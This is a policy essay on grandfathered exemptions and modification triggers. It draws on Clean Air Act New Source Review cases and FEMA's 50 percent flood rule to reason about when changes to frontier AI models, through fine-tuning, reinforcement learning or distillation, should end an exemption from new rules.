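# When changes end a grandfathered exemption: modification rules in established regulation and for frontier AI models

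## What is grandfathering, and why does the exemption need an end?

Grandfathering is the practice of exempting things that already exist from a new rule. If a town requires houses to stand at least 50 feet from the road, a house already standing at 30 feet can stay where it is. The word comes from American voting law. In the late nineteenth century, several states made voters pass a literacy test but excused men whose forefathers had been able to vote, which let illiterate white men vote and kept black men out. The US Supreme Court found such clauses unconstitutional in 1915. Grandfathering is now common in other areas of law. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, found it in the rules on air pollution, zoning, building safety, professional licences, wills, firearms and immigration.

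A system that holds such an exemption has grandfathered status. Sometimes this status ends on a fixed date, called a sunset. More often it ends when somebody changes the system enough to meet a legal test, called a modification trigger. Pollution regulators have argued over their triggers since the 1970s. Governments now face the same problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which developers keep changing after release.

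### Why exempt anything?

The economic reason for grandfathering is that a new rule costs more to apply to an old system and achieves less there. Shavell, an economist of law at Harvard, imagines a firm that fitted its factory with a smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper one came on the market. A factory built today should install the new scrubber. The old factory would have to buy it, tear out the existing one and rework the building around it, and the public would gain only the improvement over the old scrubber.

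In one of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 safety device cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 10 percent to 8 percent. That reduces expected harm by $10,000, so the device is well worth buying. If a newer device at the same price cut the chance to 7.9 percent, it would prevent $10,500 of expected harm in a new factory and be the better choice there. In a factory that already has the old device, it would prevent only another $500 of expected harm and still cost $1,000, so requiring the switch would waste money even from the public's point of view.

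Shavell limits this argument to precautions that last. Inspecting a tank for leaks is a cost that a firm pays again every year, so an old firm has no better claim than a new one to inspect rarely. An AI developer has already paid for a model's training run, and redoing it would be very expensive, but guarding the model against theft and monitoring it for misuse are running costs. Under Shavell's argument, the developer therefore has some claim to be exempt from a new rule about training, but hardly any claim to be exempt from one about guarding or monitoring.

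Fairness is another argument for grandfathering. When Congress tightened the rules for new pollution sources in 1977, it exempted existing ones, whose owners had invested under the old law. Hsu (2006) recounts the argument made at the time that democratic governments "do not change the rules in the middle of the game". This is a decent argument for giving owners time, but a poor one for exempting them permanently. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, concluded that exemptions without significant limits are not justifiable on fairness grounds.

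The last reason is political, and it may explain more exemptions than the other two. An article in the environmental magazine Grist describes the bargain. Legislators protect their existing constituents by putting most of the burden on "unbuilt factories", which have no workers and no votes. Established firms like strict standards for newcomers because they keep competitors out. Environmentalists may go along because a strict standard for new plants is progress, at least symbolically. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of the legal, economic and political research, found that an exemption is sometimes the only mechanism available. But it also found that users who expect an exemption lose their reason to clean up before the rule arrives.

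### Why the exemption has to end

The Port Washington power plant in Wisconsin had five coal-fired units, which entered service between 1935 and 1950. By the 1980s they were wearing out. Steam drums had cracked, and the Wisconsin Electric Power Company had shut one unit down because its drum might burst. The company had planned to retire the units in 1992 and 1999. Instead, it proposed replacing the drums and air heaters and repairing or replacing turbines, boilers and other equipment, after which the plant could run at its full designed output until 2010.

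The company argued that none of this would count as a change under the Clean Air Act, because it was swapping old parts for similar new ones. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990). The judges wrote that accepting it would "open vistas of indefinite immunity" from the standards for new plants. An owner could replace the drums this decade, the turbines in the next and the boilers after that, and end up with a modern plant that still had the legal duties of a 1935 one.

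The same decision explains why it makes sense to end the exemption when a plant is rebuilt. Congress had spared existing plants because building pollution controls into a new plant is cheaper than adding them to an old one. Once an owner is replacing the main components anyway, much of that cost difference disappears, and so does much of the reason for the exemption. Shavell adds that the case for the exemption also weakens with time even if nobody modifies the plant, because old equipment costs more to maintain and the available controls improve. Until it ends, the exemption encourages owners to keep old plants running, and Nash and Revesz point out that the advantage of doing so grows if owners can modernize and stay exempt. Huber (2019) calls the coal plants the most notorious example of over-generous relief from a change in the law.

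### The parts of a modification trigger

Suppose the owner of the house 30 feet from the road wants to add a wing. According to Shavell, a typical rule ends grandfathered status if the work costs more than some share of the building's value, such as 50 percent. Even a rule this short requires six decisions.

1. The baseline is the earlier state against which the authority measures the change. It could be the value of the house today, or its value on the day the rule passed.
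2. The measure of change is money in this case. A trigger that looks at what went into the change, such as money, floor area or computing power, is an input-based trigger. A capability-based trigger looks at what the changed system can do or how it behaves. The nearest equivalent for a power plant is a test of whether its emissions rise.
3. The threshold is the amount of change that ends the exemption, here 50 percent.
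4. Carve-outs are classes of change that the trigger ignores. For power plants the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carved out routine maintenance and longer operating hours, among other things. Without carve-outs, replacing a leaky pipe could bring an entire plant under the new standards.
5. The consequence can be total or partial. The owner might have to bring the whole house into line with every current rule, or only the new wing.
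6. Somebody has to decide. The Port Washington question went from the state's utility commission to its natural resources department, then to a regional office of the EPA, then to headquarters and finally to court, where the judges gave the agency's reading considerable weight.

These choices interact, and the baseline can make the threshold easier to avoid. Suppose the house is worth $300,000. The owner spends $120,000 on one wing, which is 40 percent of that value, and a year later $60,000 on another, which is 20 percent. Neither job crosses the threshold alone, but together they come to 60 percent, so cumulative counting, which adds successive changes together, would put the owner over it. If the authority instead treats each job separately and updates the value of the house to $420,000 after the first, the second job falls to about 14 percent, and an owner could rebuild the whole house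 in stages without losing the exemption.

It is also hard to choose a measure for deciding when a change should end the exemption. Shavell thinks the measure should reflect how cheaply the owner could now comply, and that the cost of the change is only a weak guide to this. He thinks emissions are no better, because a rebuild might leave a plant's pollution unchanged and still be the ideal time to install modern controls.

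### How developers build and change an AI model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these systems. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are numbers that represent the strengths of the connections between those units. A large model can have a trillion weights. During training, developers show the network examples and adjust the weights whenever it makes mistakes.

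Developers train models in two broad stages. In pre-training, usually the larger stage, the developer feeds the model a huge and varied body of text, images or other data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with general abilities. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset (such as a collection of medical scans), and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student gains much of the teacher's ability.

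Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, and the original developer cannot recall it. A person or company that changes somebody else's model is called a downstream modifier.

Regulators mostly measure training by compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, which they count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, which is about 53,000 chip-weeks, or a thousand of these chips running at peak speed for a year. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that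 chips reach only 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pre-training, so the run would need roughly three to seven thousand chips for a year. Frontier runs are far bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the EU's figure.

### Why a model is not like a boiler

Wisconsin Electric's boiler work at Port Washington would have been hard to hide, because the company needed state approval before it could start and would have had to take each unit out of service for nine months. An AI model can change much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns its users' reactions into a training signal and adjusts the weights of its Composer model accordingly. The cycle takes about five hours, including a check for regressions, so the company can ship several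 new versions in a day. No regulator could review each version the way the EPA reviewed Port Washington.

A model also differs from a power plant in that it is a file, which its developer can copy at almost no cost, as can anyone else if the weights are open. Changes to a model are easy to move around too. While training Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights, Cursor could compress the difference between one training step and the next to a few gigabytes. A plant owner who replaces a steam drum no longer has the old plant, but a developer who trains a model further can keep the earlier version, and then two systems exist where the law exempted one. Keeping the earlier version does help regulators, because it provides an exact baseline, and anyone with access can test the two versions side by side.

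The last difference is how much a modest change can improve a model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Distillation can be cheaper still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a DeepSeek model that reportedly gained much of a stronger model's skill in mathematics and coding for about $10,000 of fine-tuning, not counting pre-training. It also found that capability gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when a model is used.

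Post-training can also improve a model substantially and use more compute than the original training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Composer 2 with its starting point, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Further training raised the score from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark of software tasks and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. Cursor later trained a stronger model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of that model's compute went into the additional training, nearly six times as much as the original training used. Cursor did all of this additional training and had no part in making Kimi K2.5. Unlike a boiler, a model can have a lineage, the chain of earlier models from which it descends, that crosses company lines and splits into branches.

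Suppose a government starts to license frontier models on 1 January and exempts existing ones. (The EU's AI Act only gives older models extra time to comply.) One lab has an exempt model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In February the lab fine-tunes it to draft better contracts. In April it runs reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using a tenth of the original compute, and the model unintentionally gets much better at breaking into computer systems. Small updates follow every day through the summer, and by autumn the model can do things that would certainly have required a licence in a new model. At what point in that year, if any, should the lab have had to apply for one?

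## How does the Clean Air Act decide that an old plant has been modified?

Since the 1970s, owners of American power plants and factories have had to work out whether a change to an old plant counts as a modification. Congress defined the term in 1970 as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a pollution source that increases the amount of any pollutant it emits or causes it to emit a new one. EPA changed its interpretation of that definition in 1980, 1992 and 2002, and owners, states and environmental groups have repeatedly gone to court over its wording.

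Congress used the definition in two programs. The New Source Performance Standards, from 1970, are national emission limits for particular kinds of equipment, such as power plant boilers. New Source Review, from 1977, is a permit program for large new plants and large changes to old ones. Under both, an existing plant keeps its grandfathered status until the owner modifies it.

### The test, step by step

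New Source Review covers large polluters. In areas with clean air, a new plant counts as major if it could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, or 250 tons if its industry is not on a list that Congress wrote. The threshold can be lower where the air is already dirty. EPA described a three-part test for when an existing major plant comes into the program in *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposed rule.

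1. The owner makes a physical change or a change in the method of operation. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement do not count, and neither does simply running the plant for more hours.
2. The project would cause a significant increase in emissions. The threshold is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide, 40 for nitrogen oxides, 25 for particulate matter and 100 for carbon monoxide.
3. The plant as a whole would have a significant net increase, after the owner adds in the other increases and decreases of a five-year period. EPA calls this step netting. An owner who has recently shut an old boiler can set that reduction against the new project.

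If all three are true, the owner needs a permit before starting to build. Where the air meets national standards, the owner must install the "best available control technology". Elsewhere, the owner must meet the stricter "lowest achievable emission rate" and arrange for emission cuts at other plants to cancel out the increase.

The thresholds are small compared with the plants' emissions. Port Washington, the Wisconsin plant whose owner wanted to renovate it rather than retire it, emitted about 24,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year in the early 1980s. A 40-ton increase is less than 0.2 percent of that. So most disputes have been about whether the work counts as a change and what to compare when measuring the increase.

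### Which repairs are routine?

EPA had exempted routine work from the beginning, but it had to decide what counted as routine when Wisconsin Electric said that installing new steam drums qualified. In *Physical Change at a Major Stationary Source*, Clay (1988), then acting head of the agency's air office, weighed the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work, and found that every factor indicated it was not routine.

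The Seventh Circuit upheld EPA's judgment that Wisconsin Electric's project was not routine. The company planned to replace 60-foot steam drums on four of the plant's five boilers, which it had never done at any of its coal plants. The work would take four years and restore the 40 percent of capacity that the plant had lost. It would cost $87.5 million, or about 15 percent of the cost of a new plant of the same size on an annualized basis. Wisconsin Electric had also told state regulators that its application left out "repetitive maintenance", which weakened its later claim to EPA that the project was routine.

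A test like this makes it hard to disguise a rebuild as upkeep, but it gives the owner no number to plan around, and reasonable people can apply the factors differently. Frequency is one example. In an appendix on power plant repairs, the US National Academies reported that owners had replaced turbine blades or rotors in more than 90 percent of generating units. The job is therefore common across the industry, though it might happen only once or twice in the life of any one unit. Federal trial judges in the early 2000s disagreed about whether to judge frequency across the industry or within the individual unit.

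In 2003 EPA tried to replace the judgment call with a cost threshold. Under its new rule, swapping a component for an identical or equivalent one would automatically count as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the replacement value of the process unit. The new part could not change the unit's basic design or push it past its existing legal limits, but emissions could otherwise rise by any amount. The Port Washington renovation, which cost 15 percent as much as a new plant, might well have qualified.

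The rule never took effect. About fifteen states and several environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended it within two months. The court struck it down in *State of New York, et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

The judges based their decision on the word "any". EPA argued that "physical change" has several possible meanings and that an expert agency should choose among them. The judges agreed that it has several meanings, but held that Congress had covered all of them by writing "any physical change". EPA accepted that replacing equipment is a change in ordinary speech. The definition already had one limit, that the change must increase emissions, and the court refused to add a second one based on cost. The judges thought an agency could ignore a word that Congress had used only in "a Humpty Dumpty world". The Justice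 Department petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision (*United States Environmental Protection Agency v. State of New York, et al*), but the Court declined.

The older exemption for routine work survived because EPA had defended it as a way of ignoring trivial changes, which courts generally allow agencies to do. A 20 percent allowance was too large to count as trivial. EPA had good practical reasons to want a fixed number, but the word "any" in the 1970 definition of modification ruled it out. If legislators want a regulator to be able to set a threshold for AI models later, in compute or another measure, they have to write a definition that allows one.

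### An increase compared with what?

Both sides at Port Washington accepted 1983 and 1984, the last two years before inspectors found the cracks, as the baseline for annual emissions. The plant ran at 29 percent of capacity in those years. By 1988 and 1989 it was below 10 percent, so using those years as the baseline would have made any recovery look like a much larger increase in emissions.

The dispute was over how to estimate the plant's emissions after the renovation. EPA assumed that the renovated plant would run at full capacity all year, unless the company accepted a legal limit on its operation. Its regulations allowed this assumption for units that had "not begun normal operations", and EPA put modified units in that category. The Seventh Circuit found this circular, because the calculation was supposed to show whether the units had been modified. The court told EPA to take the plant's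 operating history into account.

EPA then redid the calculation in a letter to the company. It assumed that the renovated plant would run at 42 percent of capacity, as it had in 1978 and 1979, a rate that also matched the company's forecasts.

| Pollutant | Before (tons a year) | After (tons a year) | Change | Threshold | Permit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 2,592 | 3,405 | +813 | 40 | Yes |
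| Sulfur dioxide | 24,236 | 15,919 | −8,317 | 40 | No |
| Carbon monoxide | 144 | 217 | +73 | 100 | No |
| Particulate matter | 328 | 323 | −5 | 25 | No |

Sulfur dioxide fell because the company planned to burn cleaner coal and improve its controls. EPA accepted those figures only if the company made the improvements legally binding. Nothing in the plan reduced nitrogen oxides, so they rose as the plant ran more. The renovation was therefore a major modification for only one of the four pollutants, nitrogen oxides.

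The assumption that a plant will run at full capacity can also discourage cleaner equipment. In Puerto Rico, a cement company wanted to replace kilns that ran 60 percent of the time with a new kiln that would pollute less per hour. EPA required a permit because the new kiln, if it ran constantly, could emit more than the old ones had. A federal appeals court agreed with EPA in 1989.

EPA moved away from this assumption in stages. In 1992 it let electric utilities compare past emissions with a realistic projection, and in 2002 it extended that option to all other industries. Industry challenged the 2002 rule for still covering too many changes, while several states and environmental groups challenged it for covering too few. The D.C. Circuit upheld the comparison between past and projected emissions in *State of New York, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005).

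The court also upheld two features that favor owners. Outside the electricity industry, an owner may choose any two consecutive years from the previous ten as the baseline. An owner may also exclude from the projection any increase caused by unrelated growth in demand. But the court rejected an exemption for pollution-control projects that raise emissions of some other pollutant. It also rejected a rule that would have excused many owners from keeping records, because EPA could not explain how it would catch violations without them.

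The choice of baseline years can decide a case by itself. If Wisconsin Electric had been able to use the ten-year rule in 1988 (utilities get only five years), it could have picked 1978 and 1979, the years on which EPA based its forecast for the renovated plant. The calculated nitrogen oxide emissions before and after the renovation would then have been about the same, and the 813-ton increase would have disappeared without any change to the project. A generous baseline lets an owner return a plant to a level of pollution it had stopped producing years ago.

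### Hourly or annual emissions?

Congress defined a modification as a change that increases "the amount" of a pollutant a plant emits, but did not say over what period to measure it. For the performance standards, EPA chose kilograms per hour in 1975, measured at the equipment's maximum capacity. For New Source Review, it chose tons per year in 1980, based on how much the plant actually runs.

In a hypothetical case, a coal unit emits 400 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour at full load. Because its boiler tubes leak, it can run for only 5,000 hours a year, so it emits 1,000 tons. The owner installs new tubes of the same design. The unit still emits 400 pounds an hour, but it now runs for 6,000 hours a year and emits 1,200 tons. By the hourly measure, emissions have not increased, so there is no modification. By the annual measure, they have risen by 200 tons, five times the 40-ton threshold,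 and the owner needs a permit unless the netting step cancels the increase. Even 200 extra hours, a little over eight days, would be enough to reach the threshold.

If the work instead raised the rate to 440 pounds an hour but the owner planned to run the unit for only 4,500 hours a year, annual emissions would fall to 990 tons. The performance standards would apply because the hourly rate rose, but New Source Review would not.

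The first case is based on a real one that reached the Supreme Court. Duke Energy ran 30 coal-fired units at eight plants in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so that the units would last longer and could run for more of the day. The government sued because Duke had no permits for the work. The government conceded that the maximum hourly rate had not gone up at any unit, and based its case entirely on the extra running time. Duke won in the lower courts. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had used one definition of modification for both programs, so EPA had to measure an increase the same way in both.

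The Supreme Court set that decision aside in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007). The justices held that two programs can share a definition but have different regulations when their purposes differ. The 1980 New Source Review rules plainly used tons per year and actual operating hours, so a court could not read an hourly test into them. The justices left the lower courts to consider Duke's other argument, that EPA was punishing practices it had accepted for 20 years.

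Duke had some basis for arguing that extra hours should not count against it, because EPA's own rules exempt an increase in operating hours. But EPA had already explained at Port Washington that the exemption covers an owner who runs the same equipment longer because business is good, and does not cover extra hours that the equipment could not have run without the repairs. I think the annual test is better for deciding when grandfathered status ends. The hourly test would let an owner keep a 1950s plant going for decades as long as its hourly emissions rate never rose, an outcome that worried the Seventh Circuit. The weakness of the annual test is that somebody has to predict how much the plant will run.

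An AI rule would have to make a similar choice between testing what a model can do and testing the total harm it might cause. If a developer made a model ten times cheaper to use but no more capable, and people then used it far more, the total harm it might cause could rise sharply even though its capabilities had not changed.

### Who makes the forecast?

Since 2002 the owner has predicted how a project will affect emissions, and can usually start work without EPA's approval. In 2010 the Michigan utility DTE Energy began a $65 million overhaul at Monroe, the largest coal-fired plant in the state. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), DTE notified state regulators the day before construction started. It predicted that emissions would rise by 100 times the amount that triggers a permit. DTE attributed the entire increase to growth in demand, excluded it,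 and described the work as routine maintenance.

EPA sued DTE, and the trial judge ruled that the agency could not challenge an owner's emissions forecast until there were data from after the project. The Sixth Circuit, an appeals court, reversed in *United States v. DTE* (2013). The judges wrote that owners could go ahead without EPA second-guessing every projection, but that the agency did not have to wait years before acting on "even blatant violations". The trial judge sided with DTE again, and the Sixth Circuit reversed again in *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017). The three judges wrote separate opinions, one of them a dissent.

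By then there was evidence that emissions had not risen significantly after the overhaul. Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, an environmental lawyer's commentary, criticized the court for letting the case continue anyway. But an owner needs the permit before construction, so the requirement has to depend on a forecast, even if it seems odd to pursue a company over an increase that never came. If only the later data mattered, an owner could skip the permit, rebuild the plant, and hold emissions down while the regulator was watching.

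Ameren, a Missouri utility, replaced major boiler parts at its Rush Island plant in 2007 and 2010 without permits, and the government sued in 2011. In 2017, after a trial, a federal judge found that Ameren should have expected the work to increase sulfur dioxide emissions significantly, because the units would break down less and run more. In 2019 the judge ordered the company to install scrubbers. An appeals court upheld that order in 2021 but overturned a separate order to cut pollution at another Ameren plant that was not part of the violation. Ameren closed Rush Island in 2024 instead of installing scrubbers.

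Even so, EPA's enforcement had led to pollution controls at 461 of the country's 1,100 power plants by 2012, according to a law journal article on the Michigan case, *United States v. DTE Energy Co*. Delays in court would matter more for AI, since a model can be obsolete long before a case like Ameren's reaches a verdict.

### The 50 percent reconstruction rule

The performance standards have a second trigger, called "reconstruction," which applies even if the work reduces a facility's emissions. EPA treats an existing facility as new if the replacement components cost more than 50 percent of what a comparable, entirely new facility would cost, and if meeting the new standards is technically and economically feasible.

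A boiler that would cost $100 million to build new can lose its exemption in two ways. A $5 million repair ends the exemption if it isn't routine and raises the boiler's hourly emission rate. A $60 million rebuild ends it even if the emission rate falls, because the rebuild makes the boiler nearly new.

Wisconsin Electric argued that its renovation could not be a modification because it fell short of a reconstruction. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument. The work cost about 15 percent as much as a new plant, far below the 50 percent threshold for reconstruction, but it raised hourly emissions at three of the five units. If cost had been the only test, the plant would have stayed exempt.

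For AI models, the closest equivalent to the reconstruction rule is a compute threshold. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it will miss a change that uses little compute and has large effects. Plant owners can also stay under the reconstruction threshold by replacing equipment in stages, so EPA's standards for some petroleum refinery equipment count together all replacement programs that begin within any two-year period.

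### Splitting one project into several

Splitting is a problem for New Source Review as well. Suppose an owner plans three changes to a factory, each adding 30 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. None reaches the 40-ton threshold on its own. The netting step doesn't catch this, because it applies only to a project that is significant by itself. If EPA treats the three changes as one project, which regulators call aggregation, the increase is 90 tons and the owner needs a permit.

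It can be hard to decide which changes count as one project. In a 1993 decision about a 3M site in Minnesota, EPA looked for signs of a single plan, such as several permit applications within a short time, shared funding, and what the company had told others about its production goals. In 2009 it adopted a narrower policy, which it soon suspended to reconsider and then confirmed in 2018. Under this policy, projects count as one if they are "substantially related", technically or economically, and being close together in time is not enough. EPA also presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate.

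The three-year presumption gives owners some certainty, but it also lets a patient owner benefit by spacing projects three years apart. The 2009 policy suits physical plants, where unrelated repairs often happen in the same shutdown, better than it would suit software. A lab that updates a model every day could describe each update as a separate project with its own purpose. Nearly all the updates would be small, and consecutive updates would never be three years apart. A rule for models would probably have to measure the total change from a fixed baseline rather than depend on whether each update was related to the last.

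### Where the policy stands in 2026

EPA still applies the same basic test. It asks whether a physical or operational change would cause a significant increase in annual emissions, and then whether the net increase would also be significant. Owners still forecast the emissions.

In 2005 the D.C. Circuit upheld much of EPA's 2002 rule because it was a permissible reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024. Earlier rulings generally still stand, but if EPA redefined modification now, it would have to convince judges that its definition was the best reading of the statute. A federal agency that had to interpret a vague definition of a modified AI model would face the same test.

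EPA's May 2026 proposal deals with a different question, how much an owner may build before getting the permit. Since 1980 the rules have barred owners from doing permanent work on an emissions unit, including laying foundations and underground pipes, until they have the permit. The proposal would let them build parts that do not themselves emit pollution, such as concrete pads, utility connections and some buildings, before then. EPA argues that the current rules cause delay and uncertainty that Congress never intended. It accepted comments until 29 June.

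The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026) opposed the plan. The groups argue that Congress required a permit to construct a whole facility, and that in some areas the regulator must consider other sites before construction begins. They expect the plan to speed up construction of data centers and power plants in particular.

In a 1978 memo, EPA warned that it would be extremely hard to refuse a permit if the refusal left a half-finished project idle, and said it was better to stop construction early than to have a "white elephant" on its hands. In 1995 it refused to let builders in cold-weather states pour footings before they had a permit, partly because an owner could spend heavily and then argue that a refusal would be unfair. If the law required approval only before an AI model's release, a developer that had already paid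 for a large training run could make the same argument.

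## How do floodplain rules and building codes use a 50 percent line?

To decide whether an old house has changed enough to lose its exemption under the US flood insurance program, a local official divides the cost of the work by the value of the house. If the result is 50 percent or more, the whole house has to meet the current rules for new buildings. This calculation doesn't require a forecast like the ones power plant owners make.

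Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. People can buy the program's insurance only if their town or county has agreed to enforce FEMA's building rules. About 22,000 communities had agreed by 2019. The main rule requires a new house to have its lowest floor at or above the height FEMA expects water to reach in a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. Houses built before the rule can stay below that height. A FEMA training course, *Substantial Improvement/Damage* (2013), says the 50 percent test can be difficult to administer but is the only point at which a community's rules can reduce flood damage to existing buildings.

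### Improvement and damage

The test has two versions. A "substantial improvement" is any reconstruction, addition or other improvement that costs at least 50 percent of the building's market value before the work starts. "Substantial damage" is damage from any cause, including fire or wind, whose repair would cost at least 50 percent of the building's market value before the damage. FEMA (2013) lets communities choose a lower percentage.

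Under the damage test, an owner cannot keep the exemption by repairing only part of the damage. If a storm does $105,000 of damage to a $200,000 house and the owner fixes only the $60,000 worth that makes it livable, the official still counts the full $105,000. A homeowner can therefore lose grandfathered status because of the weather, while the owner of a power plant loses it only by choosing to do some work.

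Now suppose nothing has damaged the house, and the owner wants to renovate. The lot is worth another $300,000, which does not count.

| Project | Cost | Value of house | Share | Must the house meet current rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller renovation | $95,000 | $200,000 | 47.5% | No |
| Larger renovation | $105,000 | $200,000 | 52.5% | Yes |
| Smaller renovation, lower appraisal | $95,000 | $185,000 | 51.4% | Yes |
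| Larger renovation, higher appraisal | $105,000 | $215,000 | 48.8% | No |
| Larger renovation as two separate projects | $60,000, then $45,000 | $200,000 | 30%, then 22.5% | No |
| The same two projects, counted together | $105,000 | $200,000 | 52.5% | Yes |

An appraisal 7.5 percent higher or lower is enough to reverse the answer. If raising the house costs $80,000, the larger renovation costs the owner $90,000 more than the smaller one, and only $10,000 of that pays for renovation work.

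FEMA's definition has two exceptions, according to its *Substantially Improved Building*. One covers the minimum work needed to correct health and safety violations that an official has already identified. The other covers historic buildings. The owner of a listed 1890s cottage can spend 80 percent of its value on restoration and leave it at its original height, as long as the work doesn't end its historic designation. This makes sense if the point of the listing is to preserve the building as it was, since putting a cottage on tall piers could ruin it, but the cottage remains just as likely to flood.

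### Who supplies the two numbers?

Local officials make the decision, and FEMA's *Substantial Damage Quick Guide* makes them responsible for it even after a major disaster. The owner normally starts by applying for a permit with an estimate of the cost. Under FEMA's *SI/SD Desk Reference* (2013), an owner who disagrees with the official's figures must provide better cost estimates or pay for a professional appraisal. The official then reviews the new evidence, and in some cases the owner can appeal.

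The cost is meant to be the full cost of the work, whoever does it. Lee County, in southwest Florida, warns residents that the rule applies even if they do the work themselves or get all the labor and materials for free. Otherwise, an owner with free help and materials could rebuild a house and report almost no cost.

The building's value is harder to determine. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, lists several acceptable sources besides a professional appraisal: the property tax value adjusted toward the market price, the building's cash value after depreciation, and qualified professional judgment. These methods can produce different values, and a fairly small difference can determine whether the cost of the work reaches 50 percent of the building's value. Some communities therefore examine close cases in more detail. City of Santa Clarita's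 *Substantial Improvement/Substantial Damage Determination*, a form used in California, calls for a detailed evaluation when the answer is in doubt and the cost is between 40 and 60 percent of the value.

Officials leave out the land because the work doesn't rebuild it. If the $300,000 lot counted in the example above, the line would rise from $100,000 to $250,000, and the owner could replace the entire house without crossing it. Coastal lots are often expensive, so the rule would be weakest in some of the places that need it most. FEMA also tells officials to count any value that comes from the location as part of the land's value, so a sea view does not raise the limit.

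Even so, market value is an odd baseline. An old house in poor condition has a low value, so its owner reaches the line after fairly modest work, while the owner of a $1 million house can spend $499,000 and stay exempt. The air-law reconstruction rule instead compares the cost of the work with the cost of a comparable new facility, which does not fall as the old one wears out. A trigger for AI models that compared the compute used in a modification with that used in the original training would also depend on its baseline, and often only the developer would know both numbers.

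### Adding up projects over several years

Some communities add up all the work done on a building over a set number of years, known as the lookback period, so that separate projects count together toward the 50 percent line. FEMA encourages this through a rating scheme that gives residents cheaper flood insurance if their community does more than the minimum. A five-year lookback earns 20 points and a ten-year one earns 40. Every 500 points takes another 5 percent off premiums in the riskiest flood zones, so a lookback lowers premiums only in a community already close to the next 500-point step.

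The best evidence on the effects of lookbacks comes from the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Cumulative Substantial Improvement Period Study* (2024), by researchers at Florida State and Temple universities. Fifty-seven Florida communities earned points for a lookback, but only 12 would have lost any discount by dropping it. The average policyholder in those 12 would have paid $36 more a year.

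The researchers compared homes in places with lookbacks of different lengths, controlling for features of the house and the community. Homes with a lookback of two to five years were 2.4 percentage points less likely to have been renovated in the previous five years than homes with a lookback of a year or less. For lookbacks longer than five years, the gap was 2.7 points. House values were also 4.2 percent lower in the first group and 5.7 percent lower in the second.

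I would not put much weight on the house price results. Communities choose their own lookbacks, and those that choose long ones may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. When the researchers split the longer periods, values were 6.7 percent lower with lookbacks of six to ten years but only 2.4 percent lower with lookbacks of more than ten, which is strange if long lookbacks lower prices. Having a lookback at all had no statistically significant relationship with house values.

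The drop in renovations is more believable, because lookbacks are meant to discourage owners from rebuilding in stages. But they also discourage work that nobody wanted to prevent. One floodplain manager told the researchers that their community had dropped its lookback because owners with limited incomes were afraid to make any improvements. Another pointed out that the previous owner's spending counts against the buyer, so someone who buys a house after a big renovation might be unable to replace the kitchen for years without having to raise the building. The study's statistical analysis left out flood damage, which the rule is supposed to reduce, so it provides much more evidence about the drawbacks of lookbacks than about their benefits.

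The researchers recommended a maximum of five years and more flexibility for work that protects houses from wind. The state went much further. Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-190* (2025) says a local government in the flood program may not "adopt or enforce" a rule with a lookback period. The governor signed it on 26 June 2025, according to Plural's bill-tracking page, *SB 180* (2025). The next year, Florida's cities pushed to change two other sections of the law, but not the one on lookbacks, according to Florida League of Cities' *2026 Legislative Final Report* (2026). FEMA still offers points for a lookback, but communities in Florida, the state with the most at stake in the flood program, can no longer have one.

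The Florida experience suggests that counting improvements cumulatively is easier than keeping a cumulative rule in place once it starts to stop people from doing things they want to do. More than 70 percent of the floodplain managers who answered the survey said they could easily track improvements to a property. Cumulative counting might be easier still for AI models, since developers already have reason to log their training runs.

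### Do communities enforce the line?

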